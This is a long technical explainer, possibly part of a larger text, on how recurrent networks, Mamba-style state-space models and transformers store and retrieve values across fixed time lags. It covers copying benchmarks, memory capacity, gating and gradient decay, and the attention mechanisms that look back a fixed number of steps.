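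The most direct test flips only the lagged item. In the binary stream, this should change the probability of a given symbol at step t from 0.9 to 0.1, or the reverse. Because the generator flips symbols at random, it could have produced the edited sequence, whereas editing a smooth series often creates one that its generator could not have produced.

A long lag alone does not make a task hard if the network has to remember only one bit. In *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tried a popular benchmark in which the first number of a sequence is +1 or −1, noise fills the remaining 500 to 600 steps, and the network must name the first number's class at the end. They drew random weights until a network classified all the training sequences correctly. This took 718 attempts on average with one design, and the resulting networks also classified every test sequence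 correctly. They therefore recommend tasks whose solutions need many weights or very precise ones, and note that other ways of presenting the input could make guessing less effective.

For probes, the matching control is an untrained network with the same design, which may already retain the lagged value.

### One lag or a mixture of lags

In a model trained on a single lag, a probe can test for the lagged value. Even with these controls, it can't test for the lag itself, such as the number 20, because that label never varies. Training one model on a lag of 10 and another on a lag of 20 doesn't help, because a probe fitted to both could succeed just by telling the two networks apart.

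Henaff and his coauthors hand-built a solution to the copying problem in which the lag exists only in the weights. The solution rotates parts of the hidden state at different speeds, chosen so that every part returns to its starting angle after exactly T + S steps. The stored symbols then become readable one at a time. The lag is the period of this rotation, and it is the same for every input.

A small change to the task can make such a solution fail. When the recall signal came at a random time, with T = 100, networks of this type did no better than chance, while an LSTM slowly learned the task. *Associative Long Short-Term Memory* (2016) describes a milder change, in which the number of symbols to copy varied from 1 to 10. A rotating network that had quickly solved the fixed version performed worse on this one.

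Testing whether a model represents the lag requires training it on sequences with different lags. Each sequence can start with a symbol that identifies its lag, but a probe that finds the lag may then only be detecting a stored copy of that symbol. A stricter test leaves the lag unstated, so the model has to infer it. D'Angelo and colleagues draw a lag at random for each sequence and use the same transition probabilities for all of them, so the lag cannot be guessed from which symbols tend to go together. They also start every sequence, whatever its lag, with as many random symbols as the longest lag requires.

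The ideal predictor for such data averages the predictions from all possible lags, weighting each by how probable that lag is given the sequence so far. A model could in principle count what follows every possible context instead, but with binary symbols and lags of up to 20, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) contexts of 20 steps, far too many to cover in a sequence of 128 steps.

Suppose the binary stream uses one of the eight lags from 13 to 20 and starts with 20 random symbols. By a standard result on averaging predictors, not knowing the lag adds at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits to the ideal predictor's total loss. Spread over 108 predictable steps, this raises the floor from 0.469 to at most 0.497 bits per step. A model that never identifies the lag and weights the eight candidate symbols equally can reach only 0.94 bits, so the loss shows whether a model selects a lag or averages over all eight.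 No lag in the set should be a multiple of another, as 20 is of 10, because a sequence with a lag of 10 also has a weaker dependency at 20.

Hochreiter argues that a true test of long lags must contain no training sequences with short ones, because some networks learn a rule from short examples and then extend it to long ones. A mixture of lags from 1 to 20 doesn't meet this requirement, so success at 20 may depend on training on the shorter lags. A range from 13 to 20 reduces this risk.

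To test whether a model has learned a general method, a researcher could hold out one lag, such as 16, from the training mixture and then test on it. The model should do well if it can infer any lag, but not if it has only learned a separate look-up for each of the seven remaining lags. A model could fail this test even if it had learned its training data well, because the ideal predictor for a mixture without 16 gives that lag a probability of zero, and handling it would not reduce the training loss.

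In a related test, *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (Zhai, Grebogi and Lai, 2026), transformers were trained on a simulated chaotic food chain at three values of a parameter, which the models received as an input. They forecast well at those values, but at a fourth value, just past the point where the predator population collapses, they kept predicting oscillations. Reservoir computers, which are recurrent networks with fixed random connections and a trained readout, predicted the collapse. This test is harder than one that uses a new lag between two lags seen in training, because the system's behaviour changes qualitatively.

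### Does success carry over to natural data?

Critics object that success on an artificial sequence may be weak evidence of performance on natural data. Henaff and his coauthors cite their own networks' failure with random recall times as an example, and conclude that researchers should test new designs on a broad set of tasks as well as on natural data. Failure on an artificial sequence may not carry over either. In their experiments, the LSTM had difficulty beating the baseline on the copying problem, though LSTMs were already very successful in speech recognition and translation.

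Varying the task can help show whether a model succeeded only because the original task suited it. Hochreiter accepted that the LSTM might have an unfair advantage on the adding problem, because its memory cells naturally accumulate sums, and replaced the sum with a product. The LSTM learned this task too, but it needed 482,000 training sequences to reach a moderate level of accuracy, compared with 74,000 for the sum at the same sequence length. The LSTM therefore did have an advantage on sums, but this did not fully explain its success.

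Defenders also reply that these tasks are meant to be simple. Kent and Murray chose a square wave so that their test would measure the length of a dependency and not the difficulty of the pattern. D'Angelo and colleagues similarly defend simplified sequences because they can write down the full solution and compare a trained transformer with it. This is a good argument for using synthetic data to study what a particular model has learned, since checking that a model uses the right lag requires knowing that lag. The argument is weaker for using the same scores to predict which design will work best on speech or sensor readings, where nearby values are correlated and several lags may matter at once.

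## How does a recurrent network carry a value across a lag?

To repeat a stream of symbols k steps late, a recurrent network must hold every symbol that it has read but not yet repeated. Suppose the symbols are independent and come from an alphabet of size A. If two histories differ anywhere in their last k symbols, the correct outputs will differ at some point in the next k steps, so the two histories must leave the network in different states. There are A^k such histories, and a state that distinguishes all of them holds at least

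log₂ A^k = k log₂ A bits.

With a lag of 100 steps and eight possible symbols, the network must store 300 bits. Doubling the lag doubles this requirement, whereas the copying problem requires 30 bits at any delay.

The network needs just as large a state if it has to output only one symbol but the input specifies which one only late in the sequence, as in the lookup task described earlier. In a task from *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026), one item in the sequence gives the number of steps to look back, from 1 to N, and each of the other items is one of M symbols. A state-space model that solves this task with 90 per cent probability needs a state of at least N log₂ M bits.

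### Delay lines and travelling waves

The simplest way to store the last k values is a delay line, a chain of units in which each unit passes its value to the next at every step:

x₁(t) = U(t), and xᵢ(t) = xᵢ₋₁(t − 1) for i > 1.

After the network has read U(t − 1), each unit k holds U(t − k). A readout that copies unit k therefore predicts Y(t) exactly. For the 20-step coin-toss copy, the network needs 20 units, and its only nonzero recurrent weights link each unit to the next.

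This chain fails if a single unit stops working. White, Lee and Sompolinsky (2004), in *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, describe a sturdier version that spreads each value over the whole network. They choose N perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states, and at each step the recurrent weights move the value along each direction to the next one. A linear readout can then recover the toss from 20 steps ago by measuring the state along the twentieth direction.

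A delay line can also form a ring, with its last unit feeding its first. Keller, Welling and colleagues (2023), in *Traveling Waves Encode the Recent Past and Enhance Sequence Learning*, started from the equation for a wave that travels in one direction without changing shape. On a ring of units, this equation describes such a delay line when the wave moves one unit per step. They compared six rings of 100 units with an ordinary network of 625 units, in which each unit initially kept its own value. On the copying problem, the ordinary network had trouble holding symbols for more than about 10 blank steps, while the wave network still copied perfectly after 480, which is a lag of k = 490 when the ten symbols are counted.

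A symbol that moves one unit per step travels around a 100-unit ring almost five times in 490 steps. This works because the network doesn't have to store the blanks. In a continuous delayed copy, new symbols would start to land on old ones after 100 steps.

Keller and colleagues also set the wave network's initial weights to those of a delay line, which gave it an advantage before training began. They report that waves emerged during training even from random weights, which is better evidence that a network can learn the mechanism. But each unit in those networks could still connect only to its near neighbours, which makes waves much easier to learn.

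### Decaying traces

Most networks don't start as delay lines. A unit may instead keep a fraction of its old value and add the new input, as in h(t) = 0.9h(t − 1) + U(t). Written out, its state is

h(t) = U(t) + 0.9U(t − 1) + 0.81U(t − 2) + …

After 50 steps, a toss has a weight of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, and is mixed with all the later tosses, most of which have much larger weights. The best linear readout of this unit recovers 19 per cent of the variance of the latest toss but only about 5 millionths of the variance of the toss 50 steps earlier.

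Mixing does more damage here than shrinking. In a delay line that multiplies each value by 0.9 at each step, a 50-step-old toss also shrinks to 0.005 of its original size, but no other toss is stored in the same direction. Without noise, a readout can recover it exactly by multiplying by 194. When there is noise, shrinking makes recovery less accurate, because the readout amplifies the noise too. By White and colleagues' formula, noise with a variance of 0.0001 at each unit and step reduces the recoverable share of the toss's variance to about 5 per cent.

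A nonlinear readout can sometimes separate values that a linear one cannot. If the factor is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the unit's state works like a binary number in which each digit records one toss, and a standard 32-bit number can hold the last 24 tosses exactly. A single unit could therefore store enough tosses for the 20-step copy, but noise of a few millionths would erase the oldest one.

### Gates and compressed histories

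An LSTM can change how fast a value decays. Each memory cell follows the rule

c(t) = f(t)c(t − 1) + i(t)c̃(t),

where c̃(t) is the new content. The forget gate f and the input gate i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and its previous hidden state. With f = 1 and i = 0, the cell keeps its value unchanged for as long as the gates stay there. With f = 0.99, 37 per cent of the value remains after 100 steps.

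This suits tasks in which the network has to keep one important value through a long stretch of filler. A continuous delayed copy is more awkward because every step brings a new value to keep. One solution is to use 20 cells in rotation, overwriting one per step just after the network has used the value it held. The network must then track which cell is next and read from a different cell at each step.

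A Legendre memory unit compresses the history instead. It treats the inputs in a window of recent time as a curve and approximates that curve by a weighted sum of Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves that starts with a flat line, a sloped line and a parabola. The hidden state stores only the weights, and a fixed linear rule updates them as the window moves forward. Each polynomial equals 1 at the old end of the window, so the network can estimate the input from one window-length ago by adding up the weights. Six weights may be enough to describe 100 steps of a slowly changing temperature, but they cannot describe 100 coin tosses, which do not form a smooth curve.

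State-space models use the same kind of linear update. In Mamba, a widely used recent design, the update also depends on the current item. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, write it as

h(t) = e^(Δ(t)A) h(t − 1) + Δ(t)B(t)x(t),

with output y(t) = C(t)ᵀh(t). Here A sets the decay, B controls how the model writes the item into the state, and C controls what it reads out. Δ is a gate: a large value nearly replaces the old state with the new item, and a small one preserves the old state. If A = −1, a constant gate of 0.01 keeps 61 per cent of a stored value after 50 steps, while a gate of 0.1 keeps less than 1 per cent.

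### Memory capacity

Memory capacity, the measure that Herbert Jaeger introduced, adds up how well a network retains its inputs at every lag. In *A tutorial on training recurrent neural networks*, Jaeger drives a network with independent random inputs and leaves its recurrent weights fixed. For each lag k, he trains a separate linear readout yₖ to reproduce the input from k steps ago. The memory capacity is

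MC = Σ r²(u(t − k), yₖ(t)), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

where r² is the squared correlation between the true past input and the readout. Each readout is a linear probe for one past step. The readout answers at the step the network has just read, so the lagged value is k steps before the last input, one more than in next-step prediction.

The capacity of a network with N units is at most N. White and colleagues show why for linear networks. Let pₖ be the effect of an input of size 1 on the state k steps later. The score for lag k is pₖᵀC⁻¹pₖ, where C is the covariance matrix of the state. Without noise, C is the sum of pₖpₖᵀ over all lags, including k = 0 (the input just read), so the scores add up to the trace of C⁻¹C, which is N. A network can therefore retain N inputs perfectly or a larger number partially. The single unit with a factor of 0.9 has scores of 0.19, 0.154, 0.125 and so on,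 which add up to 1.

Jaeger tested a random 20-unit network with inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. The mean squared errors in recalling the input from 4, 8, 16 and 20 steps earlier were 0.0000047, 0.0007, 0.04 and 0.12. Always guessing zero would give an error of 0.083, the variance of the inputs, so the readout did worse than that at lag 20. When he made the input weights a hundred times smaller, the error at lag 20 fell to 0.0063. Small inputs keep the units responding almost linearly, and Jaeger found that more linear networks generally remember more.

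In theory, linear networks should nearly always reach the maximum memory capacity, but their measured capacity is often lower. A random linear network with 400 units had a measured capacity of about 120, which Jaeger attributes to accumulated rounding errors. *Memory of recurrent networks* calls such a shortfall the linear memory gap. White and colleagues note that a large random network may need exponentially large readout weights to use its full capacity, so the theoretical maximum can be out of reach in practice.

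The total is also a poor guide to memory at any particular lag, so for a known lag the relevant number is the score at that lag. When Jaeger made the weights of a 400-unit network almost perfectly length-preserving, its capacity came close to 400. With a slightly different scaling, the total was again close to 400, but the network's memory extended far beyond 400 steps and its score for the most recent past input was only about 0.5. *Memory Capacity of Nonlinear Recurrent Networks* (2025) goes further and argues that the total is uninformative for both linear and nonlinear networks.

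### Why gradients shrink across a lag

Storage is only half of the problem, because training has to find weights that store the right values. Consider a recurrent network with the update h(t) = σ(Wh(t − 1) + Vx(t)), where σ is a function applied to each unit. A small change in h(t − 1) changes h(t) by J(t) times that change, where J(t) is W with each row multiplied by the slope of σ at that unit. A change made j steps earlier passes through j of these matrices:

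J(t)J(t − 1) … J(t − j + 1).

To work out how an earlier state affected an error at step t, training multiplies the error signal by the same matrices in reverse order. If each multiplication scales the signal by 0.9, about 0.5% of it remains after 50 steps. This is called the vanishing gradient problem. If each multiplication scales it by 1.1, the signal grows about 117-fold over the same 50 steps, which can make training unstable.

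A readout can amplify a faint trace, but enlarging the whole gradient doesn't solve the learning problem. Recent inputs contribute much more to the gradient, and their contribution grows by the same factor. Training therefore tends to adjust the weights to use recent inputs first. If nearby values are good substitutes for the lagged one, this may leave too little error to drive learning of the true lag.

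At each step, an LSTM multiplies the signal along the direct path through a memory cell by the forget gate's value, f(t). A gate near 1 preserves both the stored value and the gradient, but the gate has to start open for this to help. If it starts at 0.5, the direct path carries about a millionth of the signal across 20 steps, compared with 82 per cent if it starts at 0.99.

A gradient that keeps its size doesn't guarantee that a network will learn to carry a value across a lag. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) compares a standard recurrent network, one with length-preserving recurrent weights and one built as a delay line. On the copying problem with delays of 100 and 250 steps, only the delay line did better than guessing. The networks had more hidden units for longer sequences, so a lack of units doesn't explain why the other two failed.

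Length-preserving networks can solve the task. The full-capacity unitary network described earlier is one, and it eventually solved a longer version, so the details of the design and training evidently matter. The delay line's success shows that the mechanism works when built in, but is weaker evidence of whether training would find it.

### The square-wave study

In 2024, Kent and Murray measured how long a lag ordinary recurrent networks could learn with one fixed training procedure. They tested 384 configurations of plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs (a simpler gated design than LSTMs), with 1 to 8 layers and 8 to 128 units per layer.

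For each lag they tried, they trained five new networks and counted the lag as learned if at least four succeeded. They doubled the gap between the input pulse and its copy until a configuration failed, then searched between the last success and the failure. They ran this search five times per configuration. The table gives lags, which are five steps longer than the gaps.

| Network | Longest lag in any search | 1 layer, 8 units (mean) | 1 layer, 128 units (mean) | 8 layers, 8 units (mean) | 8 layers, 128 units (mean) |
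|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37 | 13.0 | 20.0 | 29.2 | 21.4 |
| GRU | 55 | 20.8 | 25.4 | 32.6 | 41.2 |
| LSTM | 41 | 20.0 | 24.4 | none learned | 35.6 |

A GRU with six layers of 120 units reached the record of 55 in only one of its five searches. The other four gave 35, 40, 40 and 43.

These limits have little to do with storage. The network needs to store only how long ago the pulse arrived, which takes less than 6 bits for a lag of 55, and a delay line with 128 units could hold the entire pulse for longer than that. Larger networks also sometimes did worse. One-layer LSTMs reached an average lag of 22.4 with 32 units but 12.0 with 40. Kent and Murray suspect that some of these irregularities come from the software.

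The training was also short. Each network received at most 3,200 weight updates at a low learning rate, whereas the unitary network on the copying problem began to improve only after about 5,000. Kent and Murray caution that some designs may need more training to perform their best. The study therefore shows how far these networks got with little training, and it doesn't establish 55 steps as a limit of GRUs.

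### How trained networks arrange what they store

More recent work examines the states of networks that have learned to copy. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs to copy or reverse sequences of six symbols. They then tried to write each network's final hidden state as a sum with one term per symbol. Each term combines a vector for the symbol, f, with a vector for its position, r:

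h ≈ W vec(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + f₆ ⊗ r₆) + b.

The product f ⊗ r multiplies every entry of f by every entry of r, and vec arranges the results in one vector. The formula reproduced 94 per cent of the variance in the hidden states. When Zhang and McCoy replaced the real states with these reconstructions, the decoder's output was correct 99.97 per cent of the time. This intervention is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the arrangement preserves the information the decoder uses.

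The task was not demanding, since six symbols from a vocabulary of 20 take about 26 bits and the hidden state had 256 units. Smaller networks may store items differently. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) found that large GRUs closed some of their gates sharply as each item arrived, which froze that item in its own part of the state. Small GRUs closed all their gates gradually, so every item used the same directions and the magnitude of its representation indicated its position. The small GRUs recalled the sequence by outputting one item, subtracting it from the state and moving on to the next. A linear probe for a given position can miss information stored this way because no fixed direction belongs to that position.

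Neither result shows that the networks index items by their lag. In Zhang and McCoy's experiment every sequence had six symbols, so in the final state the second symbol was always four steps before the last, and a code for "second from the start" would look the same as a code for "four steps back". A network could give each item a permanent slot according to when it arrived, or it could store items by age and move each one at every step, as a delay line does. *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) distinguishes these possibilities in networks trained on N-back tasks, using decoders trained on the state when an item arrived and tested on later states.

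A network that only has to wait before responding may not need to store a sequence. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) found two solutions in small networks that had to respond after a fixed delay. In some networks, the state drifted through a region where it hardly changed from step to step, and in others it followed a repeating loop. The speed of the drift or the timing of the loop encodes the delay.

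Different weights can also produce nearly the same memory. *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (2026) trained networks to replay eight symbols of eight bits each. In one network with 72 units, the researchers had already removed several blocks of recurrent weights, and removing one more left the replay almost unchanged. Removing certain other blocks made the replay less accurate. A connection's presence is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it to carry a value.

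### Copying by state-space models

Jelassi and colleagues found that transformers learn to copy from far fewer examples than Mamba. Recent results suggest that the size of Mamba's fixed-size state, a common explanation for this gap, isn't the only difficulty. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) cites work in which a better choice of initial weights improved Mamba's copying without adding storage.

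Yarden and colleagues tested two Mamba-2 language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on a task that needs little storage. The prompt gave a name, then a phone book, and then asked for that person's ten-digit number. A model that recognised the right entry would need to store only that number, about 33 bits. All the phone numbers in a 150-entry book come to only about 5,000 bits, while one of the models has a state of about a million numbers in each of its 56 layers. Yet its accuracy fell as the phone book grew. Adding the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled its accuracy on long phone books.

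The failure came mainly from the gate Δ. Yarden and colleagues ran each prompt with the extra word (marked) and without it (unmarked), and recorded the gate values at the ten digits of the right number. When they inserted the values from the marked prompt into the unmarked one, accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked prompt. The reverse swap lowered it to the unmarked level. Enlarging the gate values at those ten digits brought accuracy close to 100 per cent, so the state could hold the number when the gate values were large enough.

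Probes suggest that the gates didn't open because the information about which entry was right appeared too late in the network. With the extra word, a linear probe could detect the right entry from the model's activations within one or two layers. Without it, the probe needed nearly ten layers, and the gates reflected the information only several layers after that. By then, some of the layers that should have stored the number had already processed it.

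*A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) proves a related limit for certain gated state-space models of fixed depth. In a regression task where the model must find a particular earlier input, these models fall behind the ideal predictor by an amount that grows in proportion to the sequence length, even if they are made wider.

With a fixed lag, every item matters k steps later, so the model doesn't need to recognise which ones matter. Yarden and colleagues' phone-book result therefore doesn't imply that Mamba would fail the 20-step coin-toss copy. Mamba would still have to learn to keep 20 tosses in order, because its update weakens old contents and writes new ones but has no built-in step that moves each toss along as it ages.

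## How does a transformer look back a fixed number of steps?

Each toss stays in the transformer's residual stream at the position where the model read it, so the model doesn't have to carry it forward at each step. An attention head only has to attend to that position. The model predicts step t from position t − 1, so the value at step t − k is k − 1 positions back. This distance is the head's offset, m = k − 1, which is 19 for the 20-step coin-toss copy.

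Elhage and colleagues write the score that a head at position i gives to position j as x(i)ᵀW_QᵀW_K x(j). The matrix W_Q turns the residual stream at i into a query, W_K turns the residual stream at j into a key, and the score measures how well the two match. The softmax function converts the scores s(i, j) into weights:

A(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σ exp(s(i, j′)), summed over all j′ ≤ i.

To look back a fixed number of steps m, an attention head must score position j = i − m highest for every position i, whatever the symbols are.

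### Sine and cosine encodings

One common positional encoding describes position p by pairs of numbers, (cos ωp, sin ωp), with one pair for each of several frequencies ω. Each pair behaves like a clock hand that turns by ω radians per step. Multiplying the hands at positions i and j entry by entry and adding the results gives

cos ωi cos ωj + sin ωi sin ωj = cos(ω(i − j)).

This is highest when j = i, so a head that compared the raw encodings would attend to its own position. Now suppose that the head first turns the query's hand back by ωm. The hand at i then points where the hand at i − m points, and the score becomes cos(ω(i − m − j)), which peaks at j = i − m. Turning a hand back by a fixed angle means multiplying it by the matrix

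[cos ωm, sin ωm; −sin ωm, cos ωm],

which doesn't depend on i. W_Q can include this rotation, so the same weights look 19 places back from every position.

One frequency is not enough to single out the target position. With ω = 1, the hand makes a full turn in about 6.28 steps, so a position 6 steps from the target looks almost the same as the target. A slower hand separates those two positions, but it moves so little per step that adjacent positions look almost the same. The table shows the sum of the scores for frequencies of 1, 0.1 and 0.01.

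| Distance from the target | ω = 1 | ω = 0.1 | ω = 0.01 | Total score | Gap to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 | – |
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 2.535 | 0.465 |
| 6 | 0.960 | 0.825 | 0.998 | 2.784 | 0.216 |
| 63 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.808 | 2.794 | 0.206 |

The target's score is about 0.46 higher than its immediate neighbour's, but only about 0.22 higher than that of a position 6 steps away. For a lag of 20, the head is therefore more likely to attend by mistake to lags of 14 and 26 than to 19 and 21. In a longer sequence, a lag of 83 is slightly easier still to confuse with the target, because both faster hands have returned almost to their positions at lag 20.

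A gap of 0.22 gives the target only e^0.22, or about 1.24, times the weight of its rival. Larger weights in W_Q and W_K widen the gap by multiplying all the scores. In a window of 50 symbols, multiplying them by 10 puts 79 per cent of the attention on the target, and multiplying them by 20 puts 97 per cent there. More frequencies help too. A fourth frequency of 0.3 widens the gap at 6 steps from 0.22 to 1.44 and leaves the immediate neighbours as the closest rivals, with a gap of 0.51. Multiplying these scores by 10 then puts 99 per cent of the attention on the target.

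### Rotary and learned encodings

Rotary encodings, which many recent language models use, don't add anything to the residual stream. Instead, each head splits its query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates them just before comparing them, the query by ωi and the key by ωj. If q and κ are one such pair from the query and the key, their contribution to the score is

|q| |κ| cos(ω(i − j) − φ),

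where φ is the angle from q to κ before the rotation. The score peaks at the offset m if training sets φ to ωm for each frequency. The lengths |q| and |κ| set the size of the score. Queries and keys normally vary with the symbols, so for a purely positional head they need a component that stays the same whatever the symbols are.

Trained language models contain heads of this kind. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) describes one in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, that always attends to the previous position. The head relies mostly on the highest frequencies, which fits the example above, where the target would exceed its neighbour by only 0.005 without the frequency of 1. An offset of one place corresponds to a lag of 2, so this head is good evidence for the mechanism but not for its precision at long lags.

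Learned encodings give each position its own trainable vector. The scores between positions then form a table, and training can raise the entry for each pair (i, i − m) separately. The rows don't have to follow the same pattern, so a model can end up with a separate rule for each position and none for positions beyond the length of its training sequences.

With any of these encodings, two heads in different layers can split the distance. A head in the first layer can copy each toss 10 places forward, and a head in the second layer can fetch that copy from 9 places back.

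### Longer contexts need larger scores

Suppose that the right position scores g higher than each of the other n − 1 positions. Its weight is then

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−g)),

and keeping this weight at 90 per cent requires g = ln(9(n − 1)). The required gap is 7.0 for 128 positions, 9.1 for 1,024 and 13.7 for 100,000. Both *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) and *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) prove that the gap must grow with the logarithm of the context length.

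This growth is slow, but a trained model's parameters are fixed, so its scores can't keep growing as the input gets longer. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that when scores stay within fixed bounds, the attention weight on every position eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If a head's score gap is just large enough to put 90 per cent of its attention on the target among 128 positions, the same gap would put only about 10 per cent there among 10,000. Researchers separately dispute whether spread-out attention also explains transformers' errors on N-back tasks.

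When the lag is known and fixed at k steps, an easy remedy is for the model to ignore everything further back, since none of it matters. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* proposes a more general remedy, which is to replace softmax with α-entmax, a function that can give low-scoring positions a weight of exactly zero. Adding more of these zero-weight positions doesn't reduce the weight on the target.

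### A fixed lag as a shortcut

In an informal experiment, a researcher trained small attention-only transformers on 24-letter sequences, each made of four copies of a random six-letter block. After the first block, two rules give the next letter. One rule finds the previous occurrence of the current letter and copies the letter that followed it. The circuit that does this, an induction head, normally takes two layers, because the first layer has to record at each position which letter came before. The other rule copies the letter five places behind the current position, which is six places before the letter being predicted. This rule doesn't depend on what the letters are and needs only one layer.

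One of the models had a single layer with "smeared" keys, meaning that each key was mixed with the one before it. This lets a single layer match content. Even so, two of the model's four heads learned to copy the letter five places back, and the other two made the most recent letters less likely. The block length never varied, so training did not favor the content rule.

The evidence for this account is attention patterns and weights, with no intervention to test it. The model also learned more than the fixed offset. A model that only copied the letter five places back would do as well on blocks such as AABBCC as on ordinary ones, but this model's loss rose from 1.24 to 2.31 on them because it had also learned not to repeat a letter. Its copying was imperfect on ordinary blocks too. If the loss of 1.24 is an average over all 24 letters, the unpredictable first block accounts for only about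 0.8 of it.

The researcher also showed the models two different blocks in a row, such as XYZRST and ABCDEF, and measured how well they predicted two possible continuations. The smeared-key model had a loss of 0.73 when the second block repeated and 0.99 when the first block returned. A strict six-step copier would have had a much higher loss in the second case. A two-layer model with a similar loss on ordinary sequences, 1.40, did much better when the first block returned (0.73) than when the second repeated (6.42). The training data could not distinguish these two models, because both continuations are the same when all four blocks are identical. Varying the block length would remove the fixed-offset shortcut, since the model would have to infer each sequence's lag from its context.

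### Attention as a filter over lags

Many systems depend on a mixture of several lagged values. If someone measures the position x of a weight on a spring at regular intervals, the measurements follow the rule

x(t) = a₁x(t − 1) + a₂x(t − 2).

Two past positions are needed because one alone does not reveal how fast the weight is moving. A rule of this form is called autoregressive. Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, treat an attention head as a filter of the same form. With two past values, and leaving out a term from the positional encoding, a single head predicts

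w[A₁x(t − 1) + A₂x(t − 2)],

where A₁ and A₂ are the attention weights and w is an output weight. Softmax makes A₁ and A₂ positive, so both coefficients must have the same sign as w.

Duthé and colleagues tested this limit on a lightly damped 1 kg oscillator, measured 25 times a second. Their model was a single attention head, without even a residual connection. With a spring stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, the true coefficients are −0.4352 and −0.9802. A head can match these with w = −1.415 and attention weights of 0.31 and 0.69, and the trained model reproduced the motion well. With a stiffness of 500, the first coefficient is about 1.24 and the second is still −0.98, so no value of w gives both signs. The trained model's output still oscillated, but its spectrum lacked the clear peak at the oscillator's natural frequency.

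The stiffness matters only because it determines how much of a cycle the oscillator completes between measurements. The first coefficient is proportional to the cosine of the angle the oscillator turns through in that time, so it becomes negative when the oscillator completes more than a quarter of a cycle. The stiffer spring completes 0.28 of a cycle between measurements and the softer one 0.14, so measuring the stiffer spring twice as often would cause the same failure. Any smooth, closely sampled oscillation needs coefficients of opposite signs, so the case that worked, the stiffer spring, is unusual.

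A second head removes the restriction, because each head has its own output weight and the model adds the results. One head can add the value at lag 1 while the other subtracts the value at lag 2. Duthé and colleagues found that a two-head model with output weights of 1.087 and −1.244 reproduced the softer spring's motion. But it does not seem to have recovered the exact rule. Each head's attention weights sum to one, so the model's two coefficients always add up to −0.157, whereas the true ones add up to about 0.26. The model may have compensated by varying its coefficients from step to step, which it can do because attention weights depend on the measurements.

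Ordinary transformers have other ways around the limit. The residual connection passes the latest value straight to the output, where it can have a different sign from what the head adds, so one head can be enough for two lags. A feedforward layer, which applies the same small network at every position, can also help. *Time-Delayed Transformers for Data-Driven Modeling of Low-Dimensional Dynamics* (Alcalde, Widhalm and Yılmaz, 2026) proposes a model that passes each past value through such a network before a single head combines them. The network also receives the value's position in the window, so in principle it can reverse the sign at only some lags. The model matched a linear method that fits separate coefficients for each lag on nearly linear systems, and did better than that method on strongly nonlinear and chaotic ones.

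A filter over lags also has to distinguish one lag from another. Without positional encodings, the head can't tell in which order the earlier values arrived. Duthé and colleagues gave small transformers the last five positions of a Van der Pol oscillator but not its velocity. For models with a two-dimensional internal state, positional encodings reduced the mean squared error from 0.00177 to 0.00002. The encodings gave no consistent benefit in the other nonlinear systems in the study, so a model's forecasts don't always depend on that order.

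### How training finds the offset

The derivations above show that suitable weights exist. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, prove that training can find them in a simplified setting. In their task, each position has at most one parent, an earlier position whose symbol determines the probabilities of the symbol at the later one. With a lag of k, the parent of position i is position i − k. The parents are the same in every sequence, but each sequence has its own table of transition probabilities. The model reads the whole sequence and predicts one more symbol, whose parent is the last position it read.

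A two-layer transformer can solve this by counting. In the first layer, a head copies each position's parent symbol to that position. This head looks back the full k places because it pairs a symbol the model has already read with that symbol's parent. In the second layer, a head at the last position finds every position whose parent matches the last symbol and averages the symbols there. If the last symbol is B, and C appears at two thirds of the positions whose parent is B, the model gives C a probability of two thirds.

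The first-layer scores form a table with an entry for every pair of positions, all starting at zero. Nichani and colleagues show that the gradient for a pair depends on how much information the earlier symbol gives about the later one, measured by the χ² mutual information. In the binary stream with random flips, this is 0.64 for the symbol 20 steps back and 0.41 for the one 40 steps back. The symbol 40 steps back is informative only through the one 20 steps back, and information can't increase as it passes through an intermediate step. The parent's entry therefore grows fastest, and softmax eventually gives it nearly all the weight. At positions without a parent, such as the first 20 in the binary stream, the gradient is close to zero and attention stays evenly spread.

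The proof covers only a reduced model with most of its weights already fixed. Training adjusts the first-layer table and then the second-layer matrix, using the exact average loss rather than a finite data set. In experiments, Nichani and colleagues trained all the weights of a two-layer attention-only model, and the same table of parents appeared. When each position had two or three parents, the model used a separate first-layer head for each one. The theorem doesn't cover that case, because proving it would require showing how heads that start out alike come to specialise.

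The trained model can handle transition tables unlike those in its training data, but the parents are fixed in its weights. If the lag changed from 20 to 16, the first layer would still look 20 places back. As with learned encodings, the first layer's table stores the lag row by row and has no rule for longer sequences.

The advantage of the true lag also depends on the data. In a smooth series, neighbouring values carry almost as much information as the lagged one, so their entries would grow almost as fast. If the output also depends on its own previous value, that value may be the most informative, and a single head trained this way would attend to it.

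### Work done in advance

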